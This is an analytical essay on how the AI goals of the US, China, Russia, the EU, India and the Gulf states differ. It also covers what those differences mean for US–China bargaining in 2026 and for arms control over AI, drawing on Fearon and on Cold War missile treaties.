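| Undersea drones and sensors | Finding American submarines | Keeping its lead under the sea |
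| Cyber tools | Delaying American forces on their way to Taiwan | Disrupting the PLA's command |

AI purchases are therefore poor evidence of what kind of war a military is preparing to fight. Ships, aircraft and bases are better evidence, because many of them suit only one kind of war. Jones and colleagues found that China still has few overseas bases and limited means of moving forces by air and sea, which fits a military preparing to fight near home. This could change, since the Pentagon reports that China wants nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three.

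Both sides want faster decisions, better targeting and an advantage in cyberspace. Of all the goals they share, these bring them into the sharpest conflict. If AI halved the time each needed to find and hit a ship, neither would gain an advantage, but both fleets would be in more danger and commanders on both sides would have less time to notice a mistake. Some military uses of AI are less competitive. For example, each country could secure its own networks, which would harm the other only by making spying harder.

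In December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that it did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". Seventeen days later, Hegseth signed a strategy for "Military AI Dominance". These positions could be consistent if Washington wants to lead in military AI only to deter an attack on its allies. Even then, the security dilemma would give Beijing a reason to try to match American targeting systems.

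## What Russia, the European Union, India and the Gulf states seek

Most race models have two players, but other governments have plans for advanced AI too. Russia, the European Union, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia all fund or regulate it. None of them has a company at the frontier, so their plans suggest what governments want from AI when they can't expect to be first.

### Russia

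In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that he wouldn't like anyone to hold such a monopoly, and that Russia would share its technology if it led. The speech is often quoted as proof that Russia wants to win, but it sounds more like fear of another country's lead. Putin's later speeches are mostly about control. In 2023 he complained that Western models were biased against Russian culture and called it dangerous to let foreign systems dominate in Russia. In November 2025 he described home-grown models as a matter of sovereignty. For Russia, self-reliance and political order are almost the same goal, because an American company could switch off its chatbot there, and the chatbot's answers could also contradict the Kremlin.

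Russia has little computing power to pursue its AI goals. In the 2024 version of its national AI strategy, the government aimed for one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. Even if officials meant the high-precision calculations used in supercomputer rankings, about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be enough, less than a third of what China's Guizhou province has. Sanctions limit what Russia can buy, and defence made up about a third of its planned federal spending in 2025. A Russian minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022. Some companies cope by adapting Chinese models, replacing one foreign supplier with another. For example, T-Bank, a large online bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen.

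The war in Ukraine has given Russia a more urgent use for AI. Jamming often cuts a drone off from its pilot just before it reaches its target, but a drone that can recognise the target can finish the attack alone. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Russia wants the same advantage. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and choose targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. Ukraine has a motive to publicise foreign parts in Russian weapons, because it wants tighter sanctions. A country with few data centres can fight with AI in this way because the finished model runs on cheap hardware inside the drone. Russia also avoids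 jamming by a simpler method, steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable.

Moscow also wants other countries to treat it as a great power in AI. Founding an alliance is a much cheaper way to seek that status than building a frontier lab, and in December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with partners in BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India and China.

### The European Union

The EU's best-known AI policy is the AI Act, which the European Commission says is meant to address the risks of AI and position Europe "to play a leading role globally". The law bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts strict conditions on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they are based in America or China. The Commission can fine them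 up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, whereas California's maximum fine for frontier developers is $1 million.

European lawmakers have delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Lawmakers also wanted to help European companies compete. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. The delay doesn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. So the EU has given way more on rules that burden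 its own hospitals and manufacturers than on rules that mainly burden American labs.

The EU is trying to build more of its own AI. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training models, which it hopes will be running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU plans to contribute €10 billion (ABC News, *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). The whole programme is supposed to reach €30 billion, but only about €1 billion was committed at the launch, and the chips will be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). The full €30 billion, spread over several years, is about a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned to spend, on average, in 2026.

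Dependence on American companies is the main reason for these plans. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes American firms as dominating almost every major layer of software in Europe, while Washington presses the EU to weaken its digital rules. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law intended to make public bodies less dependent on foreign cloud companies. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the law would probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence as an information security problem. On 2 December, seven EU countries and the Commission announced a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with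 private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Some European leaders talk about primacy too. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes French President Emmanuel Macron as saying at the same Paris conference, "we are clearly convinced that we can win this race". But he seems to have meant a race to use AI in industry. The eight companies behind his announcement include Airbus and BMW as well as the French AI developer Mistral, and Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports that their projects could be worth up to €150 billion a year. A government that wanted to overtake OpenAI would need to spend far more than €1 billion on its main laboratory.

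### India

India's government mostly wants AI to be cheap and widely available. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. It gives startups and researchers access to about 38,000 advanced chips for less than a dollar per chip-hour. At Davos in January 2026, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier ones, could do 95% of the work. As with China, this approach could reflect a preference or a small budget.

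India also wants models that work in its own languages. The government chose the startup Sarvam to build a national model. Sarvam had based an earlier model on one of Mistral's, but in February 2026 it released models trained from scratch. India is much more open to foreign data centres. Google and Microsoft pledged $32.5 billion for India in late 2025, 26 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The government's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the government put innovation ahead of restraint and decided against a separate AI law for now.

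These choices suit India, which has a low average income and a large IT industry. The industry employs nearly six million people, many of them doing routine coding and support work that AI can now do. India needs its companies to sell AI services before foreign AI takes their customers. It also has military reasons to want AI, though these get less attention in its AI plans. It has a disputed border with China, and it fought Pakistan in May 2025, with both sides using drones.

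In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit held in a developing country. India wanted to focus less on catastrophe and more on access to AI than earlier summits had. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that included a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. They promised very little, but India gained a role as spokesman for poorer countries. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

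### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want an income that will outlast oil. Oil still provides more than half of the Saudi government's revenue. The UAE has diversified more, and about three quarters of its output comes from other sectors. Both have land, plenty of energy and money to invest, but neither makes advanced chips.

The Gulf states have made deals with Washington to get advanced chips. In May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres in return. G42 had got rid of its Huawei equipment and Chinese shareholdings before Microsoft invested $1.5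 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips.

In this trade, the Gulf states' cheap energy matters less to American companies than their capital, or than power plants that can be ready years before a new grid connection in Virginia. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion or more, which is at least $10 billion a year if written off over five years. Electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $440 million a year at full power, so halving its price would save only about 2% of the total annual cost.

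Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE seems to expect to lead. Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, aims to be the world's third-largest AI provider, behind the United States and China. It also cares about what AI says, and advertises an Arabic chatbot that reflects Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. But both countries accept American conditions that Beijing would find intolerable. Beijing let in only a fraction of the H200 chips that Washington had approved, whereas Abu Dhabi wants as many American chips as it can get. These opposite responses to comparable offers are unusually good evidence that China and the UAE have different goals.

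Hosting other countries' AI also has security benefits and risks. When an American company has billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi, the United States has another reason to defend the emirate, but America's enemies also have a target there. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain.

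### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers promise to share warnings about serious incidents and to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which should cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Developers agree to have ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that there are no shared limits on risk.

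Six governments signed the declaration on the first day, and it remains open to others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Dutch list had nine signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits it.

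The Dutch list did not include the United States, China, Russia, India, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, so the United States probably chose not to sign, which fits what Kratsios had said in New Delhi. The other governments' absence is harder to interpret. France was unlikely to seek Russia's signature while the war in Ukraine continued, and a government that hasn't signed within a day may still do so later. Among companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not.

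The list of signatories can be misleading. Germany hadn't signed either, but the AI Act binds its companies to more than the Paris Call proposes. Signing was also easy for countries such as Norway and Sierra Leone, which have no frontier developers to restrain. The totals are more informative. Far more governments endorsed wider access to AI in New Delhi than signed the Paris Call on supervising the companies that build it. Some of the difference arose because New Delhi was a much bigger gathering, but it is what one would expect if most governments want adoption more than they want to make sacrifices for safety.

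### How their goals compare

The ratings below are judgments about how much each power pursues a goal, based on laws, spending and other acts more than on speeches.

| Power | Primacy | Adoption | Self-reliance | Political order | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Some | Some | Weak | Strong |
| China | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Russia | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong |
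| European Union | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong, but to protect rights | Weak |
| India | Weak | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Weak | Strong | Weak | Some | Some |

Several ratings are debatable. Russia's rating for self-reliance depends heavily on Putin's statements, because his government has built little. The EU's rating for military advantage is low because its members run their own armies, but some of them strongly want military AI, and the AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. The weak ratings for primacy may also reflect low expectations of achieving it. India's ministers, for example, might value being first if India had a company like OpenAI.

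### Do two-player models survive?

Armstrong and colleagues' model can include more than two players. With full information, each rival sets a limit on the leader's safety (the gap divided by the rival's enmity), and only the lowest limit counts. Suppose China is 0.2 behind the United States and a third power is 0.6 behind, both with an enmity of 1. Their limits are 0.2 and 0.6, so the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the third power has no effect. If China minded losing less and its enmity were only 0.25, its limit would rise to 0.8, and the third power's limit of 0.6 would apply instead. Other rivals can therefore matter more when China's enmity is lower, provided they are really trying to win. Russia, the European Union, India and the Gulf states are not currently trying to win, so a two-player model is a reasonable simplification of the race to the frontier.

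It is less reasonable to treat the gap between the United States and China as fixed, because a third power can change it. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has never let it export one to China. If it did, Chinese factories could probably make much better chips within a few years. The Dutch government isn't entirely free to choose, since the machines contain American parts and Washington would object, but its export licences still help determine how far behind China is, and a model with only the United States and China leaves that out.

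The Gulf states could eventually compete in advanced AI themselves. An Emirati university has already built a reasoning system, K2 Think, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. With enough chips, a Gulf company could keep improving such a model while American and Chinese labs paused. For now, Washington could prevent this by refusing export licences, and American companies would run most of the chips in the planned campus.

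These powers can't stop the two leaders from racing by holding back their own AI development. In the example with a hostile China, the leader's safety stays at 0.2 when the third power is removed. The EU has somewhat more influence, because American labs want European customers and have to follow European rules to sell to them. But those rules have much less effect on a model that a lab keeps for its own research, and a government that feared losing the race would probably give up European sales before it gave up the lead.

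## What different goals mean for bargaining

Other powers can affect the race between the United States and China, but only those two governments can agree to slow it. Their different goals could make an agreement easier, because they could settle several disputes together, with each giving way on what it values less. Political scientists call this issue linkage.

### Trading one issue for another

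Imagine that A and B are negotiating over the frontier lead in AI and over access to markets and chips. A wants to keep its restrictions on access, and B wants A to lift them. The numbers are invented and show how much each side cares about each issue.

| | Value of the lead | Value of access | Even split of both issues | A gets the lead, B gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
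| B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| B, if it had A's values | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5. If they trade, A gets 8 and B gets 7. But if B had A's values, no deal could give both more than 5, because every point one gained would come from the other.

In this example, both sides want both the lead and access, but they can trade because they value the two differently. Even a mild difference is enough. If B valued the lead at 4.5 and access at 5.5, the trade would still give it slightly more than an even split.

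Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied how adding or removing issues changes a negotiation. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If A and B discussed only the lead, any move away from an even split would hurt one of them. But an added issue can also destroy the zone. If B demanded a concession on Taiwan that took 4 points from A, the trade would leave A with only 4, and A would prefer the even split. A negotiator can also add an issue as a threat, as China did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths.

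The even split overstates B's chances, because the real A is already ahead. Suppose that without a deal A has an 80% chance of keeping the lead and keeps all its restrictions. A can then expect 8.4 points and B only 0.6. Both do better if B stops contesting the lead and A lifts half of its restrictions, which gives A 9 points and B 3.5. A would gain from such a deal by lifting up to 80% of them. But a government that believes it is far ahead has little reason to make concessions. If A were 98% sure of keeping the lead without a deal, it would lift no more than 8% of its restrictions.

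Only one side can be first, but Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that this alone prevents a deal, because one side can pay the other to drop its claim. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are really problems of trust, since the loser has to believe that the winner will keep paying.

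### Hidden goals

Fearon's article is about why states fight when settling beforehand would save both the costs of war. In one example, two players divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. But if each is certain of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split can satisfy them both.

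Rivals have room for a deal when fighting would harm them. A government that considers an AI race dangerous should accept many possible deals to avoid it, but one that considers the race safe and expects to win may accept none.

Fearon identifies two main obstacles to bargains between rational states. One is that governments know things about themselves that their rivals don't, and have reasons to misstate them. In the trade between A and B, if A knows B's real values, it needs to offer B only a little over 71% of the access to make B better off than under an even split. If B can persuade A that its values are 4.5 and 5.5, A has to offer 91%, so B gains by exaggerating how much it wants to be first. B has the opposite incentive when A is deciding whether to tighten chip controls. A Chinese speech about AGI could therefore overstate or understate Beijing's interest.

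A can't learn much by asking B how much it cares. If A would make a better offer whenever B claimed to care deeply, B would make that claim whether or not it was true. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Statements are more convincing when they carry a risk or sacrifice that an insincere government wouldn't accept, but Fearon points out that the most convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, can increase the risk of war.

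James Morrow, whom Fearon cites, argued in 1992 that even offering a trade that links issues in a crisis may look like weakness and encourage the other side to hold out for more.

### Promises that may not last

Fearon's other obstacle is that a government may have good reason to break its promise later, and everyone can see this in advance. Suppose B gives up the lead, and A then takes back the access with probability *p*. B can expect *7(1 − p)* points from the trade, which is better than an even split only if *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%. With the milder values of 4.5 and 5.5, *p* would have to be below 1/11, or about 9%. A trade can therefore be worthwhile at a higher risk of betrayal when the two sides' goals differ more.

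A can also restore its restrictions in a day, but B can't make up years of lost frontier research that quickly. After Washington's reversals on chip exports, Beijing could reasonably put *p* above 2/7, so it could refuse American chips even if it valued chips very highly.

Governments can protect themselves by trading in instalments, so that neither has much to lose at any one time, or by keeping something the other needs. China can cut off magnets if the United States cuts off chips. But both countries are trying to end this dependence. The more they succeed, the less each can punish the other for breaking a deal.

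Carrying out a deal in instalments also fails if one betrayal could be final. Fearon compares such cases to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A decisive lead in AI might create the same temptation.

Fearon's model of preventive war shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 point a year forever, and each values a point next year at 90% of a point this year. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but from next year A's chance will be 80%. B would lose 1 point by fighting, whether or not it won.

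1. The whole stream is worth 10 points today, so fighting now is worth 4 to B: half of 10, minus the cost.
2. From next year, A will be strong enough to leave B only 0.1 a year, because fighting then would get B no more than that.
3. Even if A gives B everything this year, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B.
4. So B attacks now, although a permanent even split would have been worth 5 to each.

B knows exactly what A wants and doesn't expect A to attack, but A can't bind itself to be generous once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers how both of Fearon's obstacles to bargaining apply to superintelligence. It concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it, mainly because states could break their promises.

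Goals can change too. B might accept chips for its factories, use some of them to catch up, and then find that it values the lead at 8 and access at 2. What it gets from the bargain would then be worth 2 to it instead of 7, and it would want to leave. A government can't easily prevent this by being honest about its goals today, because it may not know what it would want if it were close to winning. The same is true of A, which might want a lead for protection at first and later find other uses for it.

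### Relative gains

A government may also reject a deal that helps it because the deal helps its rival more. Suppose each side's payoff is its own points minus *k* times the other's, where *k* is much like the rivalry coefficient in the model by Catalini and colleagues. B gains 2 points from the trade and A gains 3, so B refuses if *k* is above 2/3. If A gave up a tenth of what it wanted on the lead, A would get 7.2 points and B 7.3, and both would accept unless *k* was close to 1. If *k* is 1 or more, no deal can satisfy both.

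Nobody can really compare a point for Washington with a point for Beijing. Governments worry more about power than about which side is happier with a deal. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most when a state could use its gains to attack the other. On that view, the United States should worry little about selling China soybeans and much more about selling it chips. The trade between A and B has this problem, because the chips that A gives B could help B take the lead.

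### Beijing in May: purchases and a phrase

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They first met during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, on top of earlier promises to buy soybeans. China would also readmit American beef and some poultry, and "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths. A new Board of Trade and Board of Investment would handle future disputes. The announcement didn't mention AI or Taiwan.

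Both governments said they would build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it. In Washington, the phrase usually means reducing the risk of war between rivals. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) defined it as putting cooperation first and keeping competition "within proper limits", with manageable differences and a peace both sides can expect. Xi said it would guide relations for the next three years and beyond, which is longer than Trump has left in office.

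Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of their agreement in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi tied "strategic stability" to respect for China's "core interests", which include Taiwan, while China's main diplomatic account didn't name rare earths. In Liu's summary, Washington wants "managed trade" and Beijing wants "managed competition".

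This was a trade between different goals. Trump wanted results to show voters before the November midterm elections, and Xi wanted time and recognition. Each could give the other what he wanted without sacrificing much. If both had cared only about export orders, or only about status, they would have had less to exchange.

The arrangements bound neither side to much, however. China's commerce ministry gave no dates, values or volumes for many of them, and Liu points out that buyers can delay purchases or quietly revise them. In a 2020 deal with Trump, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years, but Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute calculated that it bought none of the extra. Trivium China (2026) called rare earths the real test of the May agreement. Four months later, Washington was still asking for shipments to "return to appropriate levels". Beijing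 may be reluctant to restore the supply fully because it would lose its best means of pressuring the United States.

CSIS judged in *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) that Trump and Xi had made little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, arguing that their meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

### Washington in September: one channel with two names

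Xi went to Washington in late September. The Chinese and American governments agreed to hold talks on AI in November and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods. China promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and had put export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl.

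According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use its new term for AI. Beijing doesn't seem to have adopted the term. Xinhua's English account of the November meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence (AI)" and never "superintelligence". China may have accepted the American term only as a name for the talks, or the White House may have overstated what China had agreed to.

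The wording could affect what the talks cover. Washington's "super intelligence" includes ordinary AI and Beijing's *anquan* includes political content, so the two delegations could bring quite different lists of risks.

The incident channel is useful because neither government wants to mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Both sides gain without giving up anything they want, so the channel isn't an example of issue linkage. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose. The channel also doesn't solve Fearon's problem of private information, because a government may hesitate to report an accident that would reveal how capable its models are.

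At the White House, Xi said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) ("AI should stay under human control"). Beijing gave up little by making this statement.

### Shenzhen in November: human control without global rules

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI's safety risks, but it didn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel by name.

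Trump can reject global rules and still talk to China, because Washington may prefer negotiating with one rival to negotiating with many countries. In Sebenius's analysis, adding parties to a negotiation can change the result as much as adding issues. Most governments have no frontier labs and want access to AI, so a global negotiation would probably put more pressure on American companies than talks with China alone. Beijing has less to fear from a global negotiation because it already offers developing countries open models.

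The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability". Xi asked Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Xinhua reported that Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. This was familiar American language, but Beijing would have preferred him to say that the United States opposes independence. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the talks ended without any change in tariffs. American officials had said beforehand that they would not announce a deal, and Bessent afterwards highlighted an understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

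| Meeting | What Washington got | What Beijing got | What they agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Promises to buy aircraft and farm goods, and to ease rare-earth shortages | "Strategic stability", an invitation to Washington | Little |
| Washington, September | Promises to buy coal, controls on fentanyl chemicals | A state visit | Talks and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | No new purchases | An action plan, a familiar assurance on Taiwan | An understanding on military decisions |

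Both governments also got the two boards and a longer truce. The table probably makes Washington's gains look larger than they were, because aircraft and coal are easier to list than recognition or time.

### What they linked and what they kept apart

The two governments linked issues most readily within trade. China plans to lower tariffs on American goods including farm products, and the United States plans to lower them mostly on Chinese consumer goods. Both have limited these cuts to goods they don't consider strategic. Liu expects the Board of Trade to leave out advanced chips, AI, military technology and Taiwan. These limits would follow from Powell's argument about relative gains, because neither side can easily use cheaper soybeans or holiday decorations against the other.

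Washington and Beijing have linked technology to trade before. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that renewed sales of the H20 chip were part of a deal over magnets. Nobody has announced a similar deal from the 2026 meetings, including any trade of chips for restraint in developing frontier AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne.

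Keeping safety talks separate can protect them from other disputes. If the incident channel depended on a trade deal, a quarrel over tariffs could close it when both sides most needed it. In August 2022, China suspended military and climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. But separation also prevents either side from offering concessions on other issues in return for restraint.

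The larger trade may be missing because Washington thinks it is too far ahead to need to make concessions, because Beijing doesn't trust American promises, or because their goals are more alike than those of A and B. More than one of these explanations could be true, and three meetings are too few to tell which are. The meetings are evidence against the idea that rivalry over AI makes all bargaining impossible.

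Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit near Miami. They still have to finish the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip rules and changing politics in Washington as further tests of the relationship. A tariff deal would reveal little about what either government wants from AI. An offer from Washington to relax the November chip rules in return for limits on Chinese frontier training would reveal more, because Beijing would have to choose between access to chips and a chance to lead in AI.

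## What different goals mean for arms control

When rivals bargain over several issues at once, each side can get what it values most. An arms limit is narrower because both sides give up the same kind of thing, such as missiles or large training runs. They can still have different reasons for giving it up, as they did at the start of some of the most successful limits.

### What a limit needs

An arms control agreement is possible only if each side prefers that both accept the limit rather than neither. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) worked out what one side's preferences imply before pairing them with the other side's, so their approach doesn't assume that rivals want the same thing. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would rather have both sides limited than race. A government in deadlock would rather race, and one such government is enough to prevent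 an agreement.

A deadlocked government isn't necessarily planning a war with its rival, since it may want the weapons to use against someone else. New evidence about the danger can sometimes change its mind.

Downs and colleagues considered three ways to slow an arms race: acting alone, negotiating, and tacit bargaining, in which each side responds to the other's restraint without a formal agreement. All three can fail because of bad intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation or a government's weak control over its own side. Weak control is a particular problem for AI, because Washington can't promise Beijing a limit on training runs unless it can make OpenAI and Google keep to it.

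Some analysts think both sides must also want the same thing from an agreement. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that America calls stability. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Acton, McDonald and Vaddi accept that the three governments disagree profoundly about the purposes of arms control, but still propose five practical measures. The history of missile limits supports their view.

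### Inspections that reveal too much

Each side must also be able to check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this should be easy in principle, since a state can always let inspectors in. But inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state compares the gain from secret arming with what it would lose if caught. Suppose a state gives up 1 point a year to run a secret programme, would gain 30 points if it succeeded, and would lose 5 points of benefits from the deal if the programme were discovered. A successful programme is always discovered. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the deal holds as long as the rival would detect an unfinished programme at least 33% of the time. If the chance of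 success is 15%, the rival needs to detect it at least 65% of the time. Technologies that a state can develop quickly in secret therefore need much closer monitoring.

Closer monitoring can be dangerous for the state that allows it. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. But he also slept there, and Washington was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even though he had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

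Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in port. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) relates the difficulty of limiting a technology to how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the economy. Both factors make AI hard to limit. The same chips are used to run chatbots and plan air strikes, and they sit in data centres full of commercial secrets.

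Inspecting AI labs also carries a risk of theft that inspecting battleships did not. A frontier model's weights fit on a few portable drives, so an inspector with full access to a lab could steal the model that the agreement was meant to limit.

Better-designed inspections can help. For the 1987 treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled on a sensor at the gate of a Soviet missile factory, which could detect whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

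### The missile accords of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, with land-based launchers held at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted fewer launchers because they had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads.

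Each side gave up something that mattered less to it than to the other side, which feared it. Moscow worried that American engineers would build a missile defence that worked, though the Senate had come within one vote of stopping the programme in 1969. Washington worried about how fast the Soviet Union was adding missiles.

Limiting defences also helped to limit the number of missiles. If a defence stops 10% of incoming warheads, a government that wants 100 to arrive has to launch about 111. Downs and colleagues note that a less determined government might instead be discouraged and build fewer. The Soviet Union was determined to be able to retaliate, so a limit on American defences removed one of its reasons to build more missiles.

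Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage. This is strong evidence against Trachtenberg's claim that opposing objectives rule out arms control. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

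The 1972 agreement also depended on satellites. Coe and Vaynman argue that a similar 1964 proposal failed because satellite surveillance was inadequate. By 1972, each side could count the other's silos from space, so neither had to admit inspectors.

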